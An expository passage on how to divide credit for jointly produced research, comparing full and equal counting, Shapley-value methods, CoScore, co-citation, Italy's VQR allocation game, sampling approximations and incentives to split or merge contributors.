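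Some listed authors, called honorary authors, did hardly any work. *And the credit goes to …*, a study of social scientists, found that honorary authorship is common, as is ghost authorship, in which a real contributor is missing from the list. In medicine, according to *Authority and Authorship*, honorary authors can hide among the middle authors, whose contributions vary and are hard to quantify. Honorary authors should receive nothing, but the list doesn't show who they are.

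### Full and equal counting

Evaluators mostly use one of two simple rules. Full counting gives every author one credit for a paper, and equal counting, the usual kind of "fractional" counting, divides one credit equally among them. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970 – 2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) found 32 proposed methods, of which only three appeared in four or more research evaluations. The order of universities in the Leiden Ranking changes when readers switch between full and fractional counting.

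Full counting gives every coauthor credit for a whole paper, so two researchers who each write a paper alone can double their credit by adding each other's names. Equal counting splits the credit for each paper equally among its coauthors, so the swap gains them nothing. Adding an honorary author takes no credit from the others under full counting, but under equal counting a fourth name on a three-author paper cuts everyone else's share from a third to a quarter. In *Teamwork and Individual Productivity*, Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich (2020) summarise the usual complaints that full counting favours people in large teams and encourages artificial coauthorship, while equal counting dilutes the credit of a paper's intellectual leaders.

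Equal counting can also keep out people who would improve a paper. Three authors with a paper worth 90 receive 30 each. If a statistician could raise its worth to 108, adding her would leave each of them with 27, so they have a reason not to invite her. Under the Shapley value, if all four are needed to produce the extra 18, each gets 4.5 of it, and the original three receive 34.5 each.

### Karpov's equivalence

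That calculation requires knowing what the three authors could have done without the statistician. Karpov (2014), in *Equal weights coauthorship sharing and the Shapley value are equivalent*, considered the case where nobody knows this, and defended equal counting by showing that it is the Shapley value of particular games. Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu (2019), in *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability*, define two of these games. The "full obligation" game treats every author as indispensable, so a paper counts for a coalition only if the coalition contains all its authors. The "full credit" game treats each author as replaceable by any of the others, so a paper counts for any coalition that contains at least one of them.

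Take a paper worth w with k authors, and let all the researchers in a database join in random order.

- Under full obligation, the paper adds nothing until the last of its k authors arrives, and that author adds w. Each author is equally likely to be the last, so each expects w/k.
- Under full credit, the first of the k authors to arrive adds w and the others add nothing. Each is equally likely to be the first, so each again expects w/k.

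Researchers who are not authors of the paper add nothing in either game. By additivity, a researcher's share of the whole database is the sum of that researcher's shares of the individual papers:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{p\in P_i}\frac{w_p}{k_p}$$

Here P_i is the set of papers by researcher i, and paper p has k_p authors and worth w_p. This is equal counting, with each paper weighted by its worth.

For a four-author paper worth 12, each author's Shapley value is 3 in both games. Each author's counterfactual impact, however, is 12 under full obligation, while under full credit it is 0, as it was for Newton and Leibniz. Full counting therefore credits each author with their counterfactual impact when every author was indispensable.

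Each author's Shapley value would also be 3 if the paper needed any two of its four authors, or any three, because the authors would still be interchangeable in the value function. Karpov's result therefore supports an equal split as a default when there is no information about who did what, but it can't show that coauthors contribute equally. For the study by L, I and U, an equal split would give each group 30 instead of 45, 30 and 15.

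The two games can give different shares when authors might not take part. Istrate and colleagues study versions in which each author takes part only with some probability. Suppose a two-author paper is worth 12, and one author is certain to take part while the other has a 50% chance. Under full obligation, the paper appears half the time, so its expected worth is 6 and each author gets 3. Under full credit, the paper always appears. The reliable author adds 12 when joining first and 6 on average when joining second, so that author gets 9 and the other gets 3.

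Such shares have affected careers even though they rest on so little information. Istrate and colleagues report, with regret, that Romania used a slightly modified version of Karpov's measure in its minimum standards for academic posts. Researchers have also proposed methods based on the Shapley value for Italy's national research assessment.

### Filling the table from citation records

The Shapley value gives coauthors unequal shares only if the value function distinguishes between them. *A Shapley-value Approach for Influence Attribution* (Papapetrou, Gionis and Mannila, 2011) builds such a function from the coauthors' other papers. To motivate this, the paper compares two imaginary researchers, A and B, who have each published 20 papers with 70 citations in total. B has an h-index of 8, which means that 8 of B's papers have at least 8 citations each, and A has an h-index of only 4. But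 without the papers they wrote with a distinguished researcher, Y, B would have 6 citations and A would have 50.

Papapetrou and colleagues value a group of authors at the average number of citations to the papers they wrote together. Most groups have never written anything together, so most of the values are missing. (*From Citations to Contributions* (2026) gave up on using the Shapley value to divide credit between a paper and the works it cites for the same reason.) They fill in a missing value by combining the records of smaller groups, and they value people with no joint record at the highest individual score among them. Since the method is meant to calculate those scores, it starts with rough values and repeats the calculation until they settle. They also raise a group's value when part of the group has a higher one. They do not guarantee that the results meet Shapley's fairness conditions.

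In a simplified example, Vera and Tom have written one paper together, which has 60 citations. Each has also written one paper alone, Vera's with 40 citations and Tom's with 10. If these three numbers are the value function, Vera adds 40 when she comes first and 50 when she comes second, so her share is the average of the two, 45. Tom adds 10 when he comes first and 20 when he comes second, so his share is 15.

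The calculation doesn't depend on what Vera or Tom did for the joint paper. Vera would still receive 45 if she were an honorary author who had never read the draft. The value of 10 for Tom alone comes from his earlier work, but the Shapley value should be calculated from an estimate of what he could have done on this paper without Vera. If she were an honorary author, that estimate would be 60. Vera's share also depends on how many citations her solo paper has. If it had 80, the rule about teams would raise the joint value to 80, and Vera would receive 75 and Tom 5, even though the joint paper has only 60 citations.

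Papapetrou and colleagues tried the method on 1,212 authors with publications from 2003 to 2009. When they scored papers by citations, the method's ten highest-ranked authors were all among the top 15 by average citations per paper. When they scored papers by PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from influential papers, the method's top ten ranked between 35th and 272nd by average score per paper. They had no independent evidence of what the authors had contributed, so the comparison can't show which ranking is more accurate.

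### Scores that depend on coauthors' scores

Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich also use authors' other papers, but with a different formula. Their measure, CoScore, divides the credit for each paper in proportion to its authors' productivity, and defines an author's productivity as the sum of her credits:

$$s_i=\sum_{p\in P_i}\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j\in T(p)}s_j}\,w_p$$

T(p) is the set of authors of paper p. The definition is circular, because each score depends on the coauthors' scores, but it has exactly one solution if every author has at least one solo paper of some worth. A computer can find it by starting with equal scores and applying the formula repeatedly. Vera's score is 88 (40 solo citations plus 48 from the joint paper), and Tom's is 22 (10 plus 12). With two authors, the formula divides joint papers in the ratio of their solo citations, here four to one.

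With more authors, the scores depend on the whole network of coauthors. If Tom published another successful paper with a third researcher, his score would rise, and so would his share of the credit for his old paper with Vera. But two people who write ten papers together divide the credit for each one in the same ratio, even if they take turns doing the work.

CoScore is provably the only rule that satisfies its own three axioms, but it is not a Shapley value.

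- *Consistency.* If one researcher leaves the database and takes her credit with her, the others' shares don't change.
- *Aggregate worth.* Replacing several papers by the same team with a single paper of the same total worth makes no difference.
- *Aggregate strength.* If some of an author's coauthors always publish their joint work together, merging them into one person with their combined record doesn't affect her credit.

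Equal counting satisfies the first two but not the third. Suppose a third author, Uma, also has 10 solo citations, and she, Tom and Vera write one paper together, worth 60. CoScore gives Vera 40 and the others 10 each. If Tom and Uma are merged into one author with 20 solo citations, CoScore still gives Vera 40, but equal counting raises her credit from 20 to 30. Equal counting is the only rule that ignores authors' identities and makes an author's credit depend solely on her own list of papers.

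Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich compared the scores with equal counting on 73,732 articles by 29,226 authors, published in 33 economics journals between 1970 and 2015. Because many economists have no solo papers, the researchers split a fixed fraction of each paper's citations equally and the rest by score. They also divided each author's total by the length of her career. When they split between 10% and 50% of citations equally, scores differed from those under equal counting by 16% to 37% on average, and only 15% to 17% of authors gained. Those who gained tended to have many citations to solo papers, many different coauthors, or coauthors with weaker records than their own.

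One economist, who had almost no solo citations but 66 coauthors, rose from 89th place to 41st when 10% was split equally. Another fell from 59th to 97th, even though she had earned more than half of her citations alone, because she had written some of her most cited papers with a Nobel laureate. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a laureate's coauthor did most of the work.

Newcomers have a related problem. In an earlier draft, *Coauthorship and the Measurement of Individual Productivity* (2016), Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich point out that the score works against authors who have published only with a single team or a PhD adviser. In the basketball example from their later paper, Rajon Rondo of the Boston Celtics fell from 36th to 206th because he had only played alongside three stars who had also won games without him. He might have been just as good without them, but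 the data contained no such games. A young safety researcher who has worked in only one laboratory is in much the same position.

### Credit as other researchers see it

In *Collective credit allocation in science*, Shen and Barabási (2014) look at what else researchers cite when they cite a joint paper. If researchers often cite one coauthor's other work too, Shen and Barabási infer that the field associates the result with that coauthor.

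The method collects every paper cited together with the target paper and counts how often this happens. Each of these papers then divides a number of points equal to that count among all its own authors, and the target's authors collect whatever falls to them. The target paper is included too, with as many points as it has citations. In symbols, author i's credit is

$$c_i=\sum_j A_{ij}s_j$$

where s_j is the number of times that other papers cite paper j together with the target, and A_ij is author i's equal share of paper j. The last step scales the results to add up to one.

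Suppose 20 of the 60 papers that cite Vera and Tom's joint paper also cite Vera's solo paper, and none of them cites Tom's. Vera and Tom each get 30 points from the joint paper, and Vera gets another 20 from her own, so their shares are 62.5% and 37.5%. If Vera's solo paper were on an unrelated subject, nobody would cite the two together and the split would be equal. This is an advantage over the two previous methods, which credit her for any well-cited paper. The table shows how each method divides the 60 citations.

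| Method | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 60 | 60 |
| Equal counting | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value from citation records (simplified) | 45 | 15 |
| CoScore | 48 | 12 |
| Co-citation | 37.5 | 22.5 |

If Vera had added nothing to the joint paper, her Shapley value would be 0 and Tom's would be 60, but every row of the table would stay the same.

Shen and Barabási tested their method on 63 multi-author, Nobel-winning papers in physics, chemistry and medicine. It gave the most credit to the laureates in 51 of them, or 81%. This is impressive because the method ignores author order. Albert Fert, who shared the 2007 physics prize, was the third of nine authors on his paper. The method gave him 24% of the credit and none of his coauthors more than about 11%.

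The method sometimes chose the wrong coauthor. For a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers, it gave 40% of the credit to Arthur Ashkin, who had done influential earlier work in the field, and 24% to Steven Chu, who won the Nobel Prize for this work. Chu got more credit than Ashkin when the researchers counted only co-cited papers published after 1985. For both papers behind the 2011 physics prize, the method chose an astronomer who had coauthored both but led neither.

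A deeper limitation of the test is that Nobel committees also respond to reputation. Many people think Jocelyn Bell should have shared the 1974 prize for the discovery of pulsars, which went to Antony Hewish. On the five-author discovery paper, the method gives Hewish 25% of the credit and Bell 19%. This agrees with the committee's choice, but it is little evidence that the committee was right. Shen and Barabási say that they measure perceived contributions, and they warn against using the method alone. They also found that most laureates' shares rose after they won the prize, even though they had finished their work on the paper long before.

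Citations also take years to accumulate. A test of a new AI model may be most useful in the weeks before the model's release, when nobody has cited the test yet.

### Crediting groups of researchers

A funder may care more about which group to keep together than about any individual's share. *Identification of core sub-team on scientific collaboration networks with Shapley method* (Zhou et al., 2025) treats a group within a larger team as a single contributor. The method draws random sets of the group's collaborators, calculates the h-index with and without the group, and averages the differences. A search algorithm chooses which groups to try because there are too many to check.

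They applied this to 61 teams, starting from researchers at a university in Shanghai. A good method should find a small core that accounts for most of a team's output. Theirs came first in 67% of the teams when output was measured by papers and 69% when it was measured by citations. The best of the five other methods, which favours people who connect otherwise separate colleagues, came first in 26% and 23%. But the comparison favoured the Shapley method because it uses the h-index, which already contains information about papers and citations, while the other methods use only the pattern of collaboration.

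In one team of 15, the method left the researcher with the third-highest personal h-index out of the core, because he or she had written only three papers with the team. This is better than giving researchers credit for their fame elsewhere. The method also gave one group of four a higher value than a group of five that had written more papers, because the four had a higher joint h-index. Because it evaluates a whole body of work, it would be little help in dividing credit for a single safety study.

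### What contribution statements could add

Many journals now ask authors to state who designed a study, analysed the data or wrote the text, information that citation records don't contain. Flores-Szwagrzak and Treibich suggest splitting a paper into several artificial papers, one for each role, and dividing the credit for each among the people who filled that role.

Suppose groups L, I and U state that L and I ran the tests and I and U did the analysis, and the funder assigns 60 of the 90 points to testing and 30 to analysis. With an equal split within each role, L gets 30, I gets 45 and U gets 15. This is already more informative than giving each group 30. But the analysis would have been impossible without the tests, so the 30 points for it depended on all three groups. Splitting those points equally among the three brings the totals to 40 for L, 40 for I and 10 for U.

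The remaining difference from 45, 30 and 15 comes from facts that a list of roles leaves out, such as L's ability to run crude tests alone, or the value U could have added to L's work without I. Access to the model is especially easy to undervalue because granting it may take L very little effort, but without it, I and U would have produced a study worth only 20.

A contribution statement on a safety paper by several laboratories would therefore be more useful if it also covered alternatives. The authors could say whether the tests could have used another model, whether the laboratory that supplied the model had staff who could have designed the tests, and which analyses needed access that only that laboratory could give. These answers would help the funder estimate what smaller teams could have produced, though someone would still have to put a value on each result.

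The authors would also be describing their own importance, and Yang and colleagues say existing statements are prone to bias. Edit histories and code repositories could help check who did the work. But they can't show what L would have done if I had refused to take part, and L may be the only one who knows.

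## Computing shares for Italy's research assessment

A funder can only estimate what L could have done without I. In Italy's national research assessment, a computer can calculate the corresponding figures from a list of papers and their scores. The public agency ANVUR runs the assessment, known as the VQR (Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca, or research quality evaluation). Computer scientists at the University of Calabria and Sapienza University of Rome have proposed using the Shapley value to divide each university's score, and have computed the shares for Sapienza's 3,562 participating researchers.

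### How universities earned and divided their scores

In the exercise covering 2011–2014, each university submitted at most two publications per researcher and assigned each publication to one of its authors, so a paper by two colleagues counted toward only one author's limit. ANVUR scored each publication at 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1. The university's score was the sum of these scores, and the government distributed research funds in proportion to it over the following years.

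*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues, 2018) describes other uses of the scores. ANVUR credited each department with the publications assigned to its members, and judged universities' recent hires in the same way. For PhD committees, it counted the best submitted publications that each member had coauthored, regardless of whom they were assigned to.

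Suppose a university may submit only one publication per researcher. Researchers A and B wrote a joint paper worth 10, and A also wrote a solo paper worth 4. B has nothing else to submit, so the university does best by assigning the joint paper to B and the solo paper to A, for a total of 14. Under the department rule, A then gets 4 and B gets 10, even though A worked on both papers and B on only one.

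A could avoid this by insisting on keeping the joint paper. A's score would rise to 10, but B would have nothing to submit and the university's total would fall to 10. In *Un metodo fair per la valutazione di singoli, gruppi e dipartimenti*, Gianluigi Greco and Francesco Scarcello report that some professors kept their best work for themselves in the previous exercise, which covered 2004–2010. This sometimes lowered the scores of recently hired colleagues, which hurt the university's funding a second time. Greco and Scarcello also warn that the rule discourages people in different departments from working together.

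The rule for PhD committees doesn't depend on who was assigned what, but it counts joint papers more than once. A and B would each get 10 points, for a total of 20, when their university earned 14. Scaling the scores down wouldn't fix this, because people who had written a few good papers together would still gain at the expense of everyone else.

Another popular suggestion was to give researchers the average score of their submitted papers. A would then get 7 and B 10, so A would lose by having a second paper submitted. The average can also change arbitrarily. In an example by Lupia and colleagues, one researcher's average rises from 7.67 to 8.5 when the university replaces a paper with another of the same worth.

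### A value for every group of colleagues

Greco and Scarcello (2013), in *Fair division rules for funds distribution*, proposed a rule based on the Shapley value. Their value function comes from an allocation game, in which a coalition is worth the highest total score that its members could obtain by sharing out the papers they have written:

$$v(S)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{i\in S}\ \sum_{p\in\pi(i)}w_p$$

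Here w_p is the score of paper p, and π is an assignment that gives each member i of the coalition at most k of the papers i has written, without giving any paper to two people. The limit k was two for universities in 2011–2014 and is one in the small case.

If only A were on the staff, the university would submit the joint paper, so v(A) = 10. The same is true of B, so v(B) = 10. With both on the staff, v(AB) = 14. Each adds 10 when joining first and 4 when joining second, so each has a share of 7, the average of the two.

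The value of 10 for A alone means that the university could still have submitted the joint paper if B had not worked there, not that A could have written it without B. This assumption is realistic because, when coauthors worked at different universities, each university could submit the same paper. The research has already taken place, and the only hypothetical is what the university would have submitted with a smaller staff.

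The shares don't depend on which of several equally good selections the university makes. They also remove A's reason to keep the joint paper. If A kept it, the university would submit only that paper. The value v would then be 10 for A alone, for B alone and for both together, so each share would fall from 7 to 5.

Universities chose which papers to submit partly from authors' own estimates of their quality, so an author could also have tried to influence the choice by exaggerating. Greco and Scarcello (2014), in *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems*, prove that honest estimates are each researcher's best strategy under a payment rule based on these shares. The rule calculates the shares only from ANVUR's scores, so a false estimate can affect them only by changing the selection, and a worse selection never raises the author's own share. The rule needs no penalties for wrong estimates,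 so it doesn't punish authors who misjudge a paper in good faith.

In the allocation game, a researcher adds less when joining a larger coalition, because colleagues compete to submit the same papers, whereas each group in the study by L, I and U adds more. Greco and Scarcello prove that the share of any researcher, or of any group such as a department, lies between its counterfactual impact and what it would be worth alone. For A, these figures are 4 and 10. A department never gets less than the university would lose without it, but it may get less than it could earn as a separate institution. If A and B worked at different universities, each could submit the joint paper and earn 10. No division of 14 can give both of them that much, so the core is empty.

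### Whether the equal split is fair to A

A wrote half of one paper and all of another, so A may well object to getting the same share as B. Equal counting would give 9 to A and 5 to B.

| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers assigned by the university | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Best submitted paper | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average of submitted papers | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Equal counting | 9 | 5 | 14 |
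| Shapley value of the allocation game | 7 | 7 | 14 |

The argument for the equal split is that A and B are equally useful to the university under the rules of the exercise. If either left, the university would earn 10 instead of 14. A's solo paper has a place in the submission, and so earns money, only because B is there to submit the joint one.

The split is much harder to defend as a record of who did the research. If A had never written the solo paper, each would have received 5, so B gains 2 from a paper that B had nothing to do with. The limit on submissions causes this. If each researcher could submit two papers, A alone would be worth 14, B alone 10, and the two together 14. Their shares would then be 9 and 5, as under equal counting. More generally, when no researcher has more papers than they may submit, the allocation game is the same as the "full credit" game, whose Shapley value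 is equal counting.

The effect is smaller in an example that Greco and Scarcello give for the 2004–2010 exercise, in which universities submitted three papers per researcher. Two researchers have one excellent joint paper, worth 1. The first also has two excellent papers and a good one, worth 0.8, and the second has two good papers and a worthless one. The university assigns the joint paper to the second researcher, so the department rule gives the first 2.8 and the second 2.6, while the Shapley value gives them 2.9 and 2.5. Under the Shapley value, each keeps the full value of their two best solo papers, and they split the value of the joint paper and the first researcher's good paper equally.

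The limit also rewards honorary authorship. Suppose A had written both papers in the small case alone, and B had written nothing. The university could submit only the paper worth 10, so A would get 10 and B would get 0. If A then added B's name to the paper worth 4, the university would earn 14, A would still get 10, and B would get 4. Honest reporting of quality doesn't prevent this, because the false information is in the list of authors. A safety funder that accepted only one result per group would create the same incentive, since a group with an extra result could let another group submit it.

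### Why exact calculation fails

A computer can easily find the value of one coalition by solving a matching problem that pairs researchers with papers. The time needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of researchers. The difficulty is the number of coalitions, which has 1,073 digits for the 3,562 researchers at Sapienza.

For some games, such as the "full credit" game, a formula gives the Shapley value without going through the coalitions. But Greco and Scarcello prove that calculating the Shapley value of an allocation game is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. A #P-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. No known algorithm solves such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size.

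Many other Shapley calculations are #P-hard too, including those for voting games in which parties have different numbers of seats. For allocation games, the problem stays hard even if each paper gets one of only two possible scores. These results concern the worst case, and a real university's records may be much easier to handle.

### Making the problem smaller

Lupia and colleagues started with 3,562 researchers and 5,909 publications. ANVUR discloses a publication's score only to its authors, so the team estimated the scores from ANVUR's published assessment tables. The tables didn't cover every field, so the results are a test of the method and can't show exactly what each researcher should have received.

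They then simplified the problem in ways that leave every share unchanged.

- *Separate groups.* If no one in one group has written a paper with anyone in another, additivity makes it possible to calculate the two groups' shares separately.
- *Worthless papers.* A paper that scores 0 adds nothing to any coalition, but it can link researchers who would otherwise be in separate groups. Lupia and colleagues removed 2,323 such papers.
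- *Researchers who don't compete.* If a researcher adds as much to the full staff as he or she would be worth alone, that amount is the researcher's share. If B had a solo paper worth 10, for example, A and B could submit 20 points' worth of papers together and 10 each alone, so their joint paper would no longer matter.
- *Papers an author would never need.* Some papers are worth so little that a particular author always has something better to submit. Removing the link between that author and the paper can split a group further.

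After the third step, only 1,135 researchers were left. In the end there were 159 separate groups. The largest had 685 members, the next largest had 15, and the rest had fewer than 10. An exact calculation took a few milliseconds for each of the smallest groups, but the group of 685 was still far too large to calculate exactly.

### Setting limits on a share

A researcher adds less to larger coalitions, so A's share must lie between 4, the value A adds to the full staff, and 10, the value of A alone. Lupia and colleagues narrow such ranges by looking at a researcher's coauthors, who most affect what the researcher adds.

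For each possible set of a researcher's coauthors, they calculate the probability that exactly those coauthors come earlier in a random order. They then calculate what the researcher would add in the least favourable case, where everyone who isn't a coauthor has also joined, and in the most favourable case, where none of those people has. Averaging over all sets of coauthors gives a lower and an upper limit on the share. For A and B, both limits are 7, because nobody else is on the staff.

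In a sample of 26 researchers, the two limits were the same for everyone, so they gave the exact shares. But the number of sets doubles with each coauthor, so a researcher with 19 coauthors has 524,288. In the group of 685, Lupia and colleagues calculated these lower limits for the 681 people with at most 19 coauthors, and used the cruder limit for the other four. This took about 160 hours on a server with two processors.

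### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random sample of them. The computer shuffles the list of contributors, adds them to the group one at a time, and records how much each one changes the group's value. It repeats the process many times, and each contributor's estimated share is the average of their recorded changes. The estimated shares still add up to the total value.

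Lupia and colleagues first used a version by Liben-Nowell and colleagues (2012), which keeps the error within a chosen percentage of the correct share, with a chosen probability. In their tests, they skipped between 18% and 30% of the matching calculations, because someone who joins before any coauthor adds exactly what he or she is worth alone. When they allowed errors of up to 30%, the largest actual error was about 1% in a group of 15 and about 0.01% in a group of 26.

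However, guaranteeing an error of at most 5% with 99% probability for the group of 685 requires about 19 billion orders, and Lupia and colleagues estimated that the calculation would take 3.33 years.

They therefore turned to a limit that Maleki and colleagues (2013) derived from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about how far the average of a random sample can be from the true average. To estimate contributor i's share to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ_i, it is enough to take

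$$m_i=\left\lceil\frac{r_i^2\,\ln(2/\delta_i)}{2\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

samples, where r_i is the difference between the most and the least that i can add. For A this is 10 − 4 = 6. A contributor who adds nearly the same amount to every coalition needs few samples, and most researchers at Sapienza had fairly small ranges.

With this method, the group of 685 took 11.75 hours. However, the formula limits the error in points, so keeping the error within 5% of the correct share requires knowing roughly how large the share is. Lupia and colleagues used their lower limits for this. Those limits took another 160 hours, so the total was about a week.

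The faster method was less accurate in the small tests, where its largest errors were between 9% and 10% with the same allowance of 30%. This may be only because it took fewer samples, but the way it drew them may also have mattered. Lupia and colleagues describe the program as choosing uniformly from the subsets of a researcher's colleagues. If every subset is equally likely, the average approaches the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value, which gives every *size* of subset the same total weight.

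In their example with three researchers and a total of 45, one researcher adds 17 alone, 13 or 14 when joining one colleague, depending on which, and 13 when joining both. The plain average of these four numbers is 14.25, but the Shapley value is 14.5. The plain averages for all three researchers add up to 44.25, which is 0.75 short of the total, and drawing more subsets would not close the gap. Shuffling the whole list avoids the problem, and so does choosing the subset's size at random before choosing its members.

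### How many orders are enough

Suppose 100 people contribute to a project, and the most and the least that anyone can add lie between 0 and 1. An evaluator wants all 100 estimated shares to be within 0.01 of the correct values, with 95% probability. The 5% chance of failure can be split into 0.05% for each person, because the chance that at least one estimate fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The number of orders is then

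$$m=\frac{\ln(2/0.0005)}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 41{,}500$$

The same orders can be used for every contributor. Each order requires 100 coalition values, so the calculation uses about 4 million in all, instead of the 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, in the full table. With 1,000 contributors, the number of orders needed rises only to about 53,000. Halving the permitted error, however, requires four times as many orders.

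If the whole project is worth 1, the average share of 100 people is 0.01, so an error of 0.01 could be as large as a typical person's entire share. Reducing the error to a tenth of the average share would take 100 times as many orders and over 400 million coalition values. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so fewer orders may be enough if most people usually add very little. Maleki and colleagues give a limit for cases where the variance of the contributions is known.

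### When each value is a judgement

At Sapienza, each coalition's value was the solution to a matching problem, and a server could solve millions of these problems. In a safety project, someone has to judge what each set of contributors would have achieved without the rest. At one minute per judgement, 4 million judgements would take one person about 35 years of full-time work.

Sampling doesn't help much with smaller projects either. Ten groups have 1,023 possible coalitions. Sampling 100 random orders would take about 1,000 judgements, and Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee the shares only to within 0.17 on the same scale from 0 to 1, so it would be better to fill in the whole table.

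More samples also can't correct a systematic error in the judgements. If an evaluator always underestimates what teams could do without access to a laboratory's model, the laboratory's estimated share will converge on a value that is too high. The error limits describe how well a sample represents the value function and don't account for errors in the function itself.

The simplifications carry over better to AI safety research. If 12 groups work on four unrelated studies, with three groups in each, an evaluator needs 28 coalition values instead of 4,095. This works only if the studies are separate, and shared software or data could link them just as a joint paper links two researchers. Treating everyone in an organisation as one contributor also reduces the number of values needed, and some projects have tried using language models to estimate them.

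An evaluator could also find the simplest limits on a share with few judgements, though the range may be too wide to be useful. In the study by L, I and U, a member's contribution grows with the size of the coalition it joins, so L's share must be at least the 20 it could produce alone and at most the 70 that would be lost without it. That range would hardly settle whether L deserves 45.

### What became of the proposal

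*On the Shapley value and its application to the Italian VQR* (Demetrescu, Lupia and colleagues, 2019) compares the official scores of Sapienza's departments and researchers with their Shapley shares and finds significant differences. It concludes that the official rules could be improved. The comparison shows that the choice of rule matters in practice, but it can't show which scores are fairer. That depends on whether B should benefit from A's solo paper.

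In their Italian article, Greco and Scarcello wrote that the University of Calabria was already implementing the method. There is no sign that ANVUR or the ministry ever adopted it. For the exercise covering 2020–2024, the Università degli Studi di Palermo assessed its economics department mainly by an indicator comparing the department's research quality with the national average. Università della Tuscia's *Modello di valutazione delle prestazioni e di distribuzione delle risorse ai dipartimenti* (2024) divides money among departments by their latest VQR results and other measures, such as student numbers.

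## Organisations and individuals in one safety study

In the Italian assessment, each university's staff list determined who counted as a contributor. For a safety study, someone has to draw up that list, and the shares depend on it. The charity's credit for vaccinations similarly depended on whether the Indian government counted as one party or ten.

In a hypothetical study, laboratories A, B and C develop a method for detecting when a language model is lying. A funder values the result at 90, and there would have been no result without all three, so the Shapley value gives each laboratory 30. A then points out that three of its teams worked on the study and that each was indispensable. Counting those teams separately makes five necessary contributors, who receive 18 each. A's total rises to 54, while B and C drop to 18 each, although everyone did the same work.

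Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give a general formula for such cases. If n contributors are all necessary and one of them splits into k necessary parts, its total is multiplied by

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

which is 9/5 for A. As A lists more and more necessary teams, its total approaches the whole 90. A needn't lie to achieve this, because its teams may really have been indispensable. But B and C probably had indispensable teams too. If each laboratory lists three, there are nine contributors with 10 each, and every laboratory is back at 30. A gains only by describing itself in more detail than the others do.

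### When splitting pays and when merging pays

In other studies, listing an organisation's teams separately can raise or lower its total share. Suppose either A or B could have done all the work alone, so that each receives 45. If A lists two teams that could each have done the work alone, the three interchangeable contributors receive 30 each, and A's total rises to 60. But if A could have done the work only with both teams, listing them separately lowers its total to 30. B then adds the whole 90 unless both of A's teams come before it, which happens in a third of the orders, so B receives 60 and A's teams receive 15 each.

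Organisations can also gain by merging. Suppose an institute has designed a test and needs a model from one of two laboratories to run it. This reverses the earlier case of one laboratory and two institutes, so the institute receives 60 and the laboratories 15 each. If the laboratories merge, the institute can no longer turn to a competitor, and the merged laboratory receives 45 instead of the combined 30.

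| What the study needs | Total as one contributor | Total as several |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, and all three of A's teams | 30 | 54 |
| A or B, and either of A's two teams is enough | 45 | 60 |
| A or B, and A needs both of its teams | 45 | 30 |
| The institute and one of two laboratories (the laboratories' total) | 45 | 30 |

The decomposition into elementary projects explains the pattern. If a part of the result is worth λ and needs t contributors, including X and Y, then X and Y together receive 2λ/t from it when separate and λ/(t − 1) when merged. These amounts are equal if the part needs only X and Y. If it also needs somebody else, 2/t is larger than 1/(t − 1), so X and Y receive more by staying separate when λ is positive and by merging when λ is negative.

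The institute could produce 90 with either laboratory, but having both adds nothing, so the part that involves all three is −90. The laboratories bear 60 of that loss when separate and 45 when merged, so they gain 15 by merging. In the earlier study by L, I and U, no part involves all three, so no two of them could gain or lose by merging.

*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) restates a result by Segal that expresses the same idea without the decomposition. Two contributors gain from merging if the presence of outsiders makes them less useful to each other, and lose if it makes them more useful to each other, regardless of how well the two work together on their own.

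Splitting can also increase an owner's total when every contributor is useful but none is necessary. Suppose one dataset is worth 60, any two are worth 80 and all three are worth 90. If three owners hold one dataset each, each receives 30. An owner who holds two receives 55 by reporting them under one name, and 60 by reporting them under two. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this kind of splitting a "shell company attack". They prove that it raises an owner's expected total whenever the value of data levels off in roughly this way, which is common in machine learning.

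So *Shapley Values II* (Sempere 2020) goes too far in saying that the Shapley value gives agents an incentive to "split as much as possible". In one of its puzzles, two groups rescue 30 puppies together. One group pulls them out of the water and the other dries them, so each gets credit for 15. If the drying group spins off a third group to look after the towels, each of the three gets credit for 10, and the two drying groups together get 20. Everyone is necessary here, as in A's case.

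*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) shows that contributors can gain by merging even when they add more to larger coalitions. For example, if four identical contributors produce 1 alone, 3 in pairs, 6 in threes and 9 together, the Shapley value gives each of them 2.25. If two of them merge, their combined share rises from 4.5 to 4⅔.

### Sempere's four wishes

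Sempere discusses the splitting problem as part of a broader argument that no rule for dividing credit can have every desirable property. He would like a rule to have four properties beyond the four axioms.

- *Irrelevance of cabals.* A group that acts as one agent should receive exactly the sum of what its members would have received separately.
- *Protection against parasites.* Credit should be proportional to effort.
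- *Agency agnosticism.* The rule shouldn't depend on which causes of a result count as agents.
- *Elegance in happenstance.* Someone who spends a fortune on an almost hopeless project shouldn't look wise because a stranger happens to rescue it.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms, and it has none of these properties, so no rule that satisfies the axioms can have any of them. Sempere calls this result obvious and probably not original, and compares it to the impossibility theorems about voting, which mean that people have to choose between imperfect systems.

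Giving up additivity or the null axiom wouldn't resolve the conflict for cabals, so the problem goes further than his argument shows. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no rule can treat interchangeable contributors alike, pay out the full total and remove every incentive to merge or split. In the study by A, B and C, for example, any rule that meets the first two conditions must pay 30 each when there are three necessary contributors and 18 each when there are five, so A's total rises from 30 to 54 when it lists its three teams separately.

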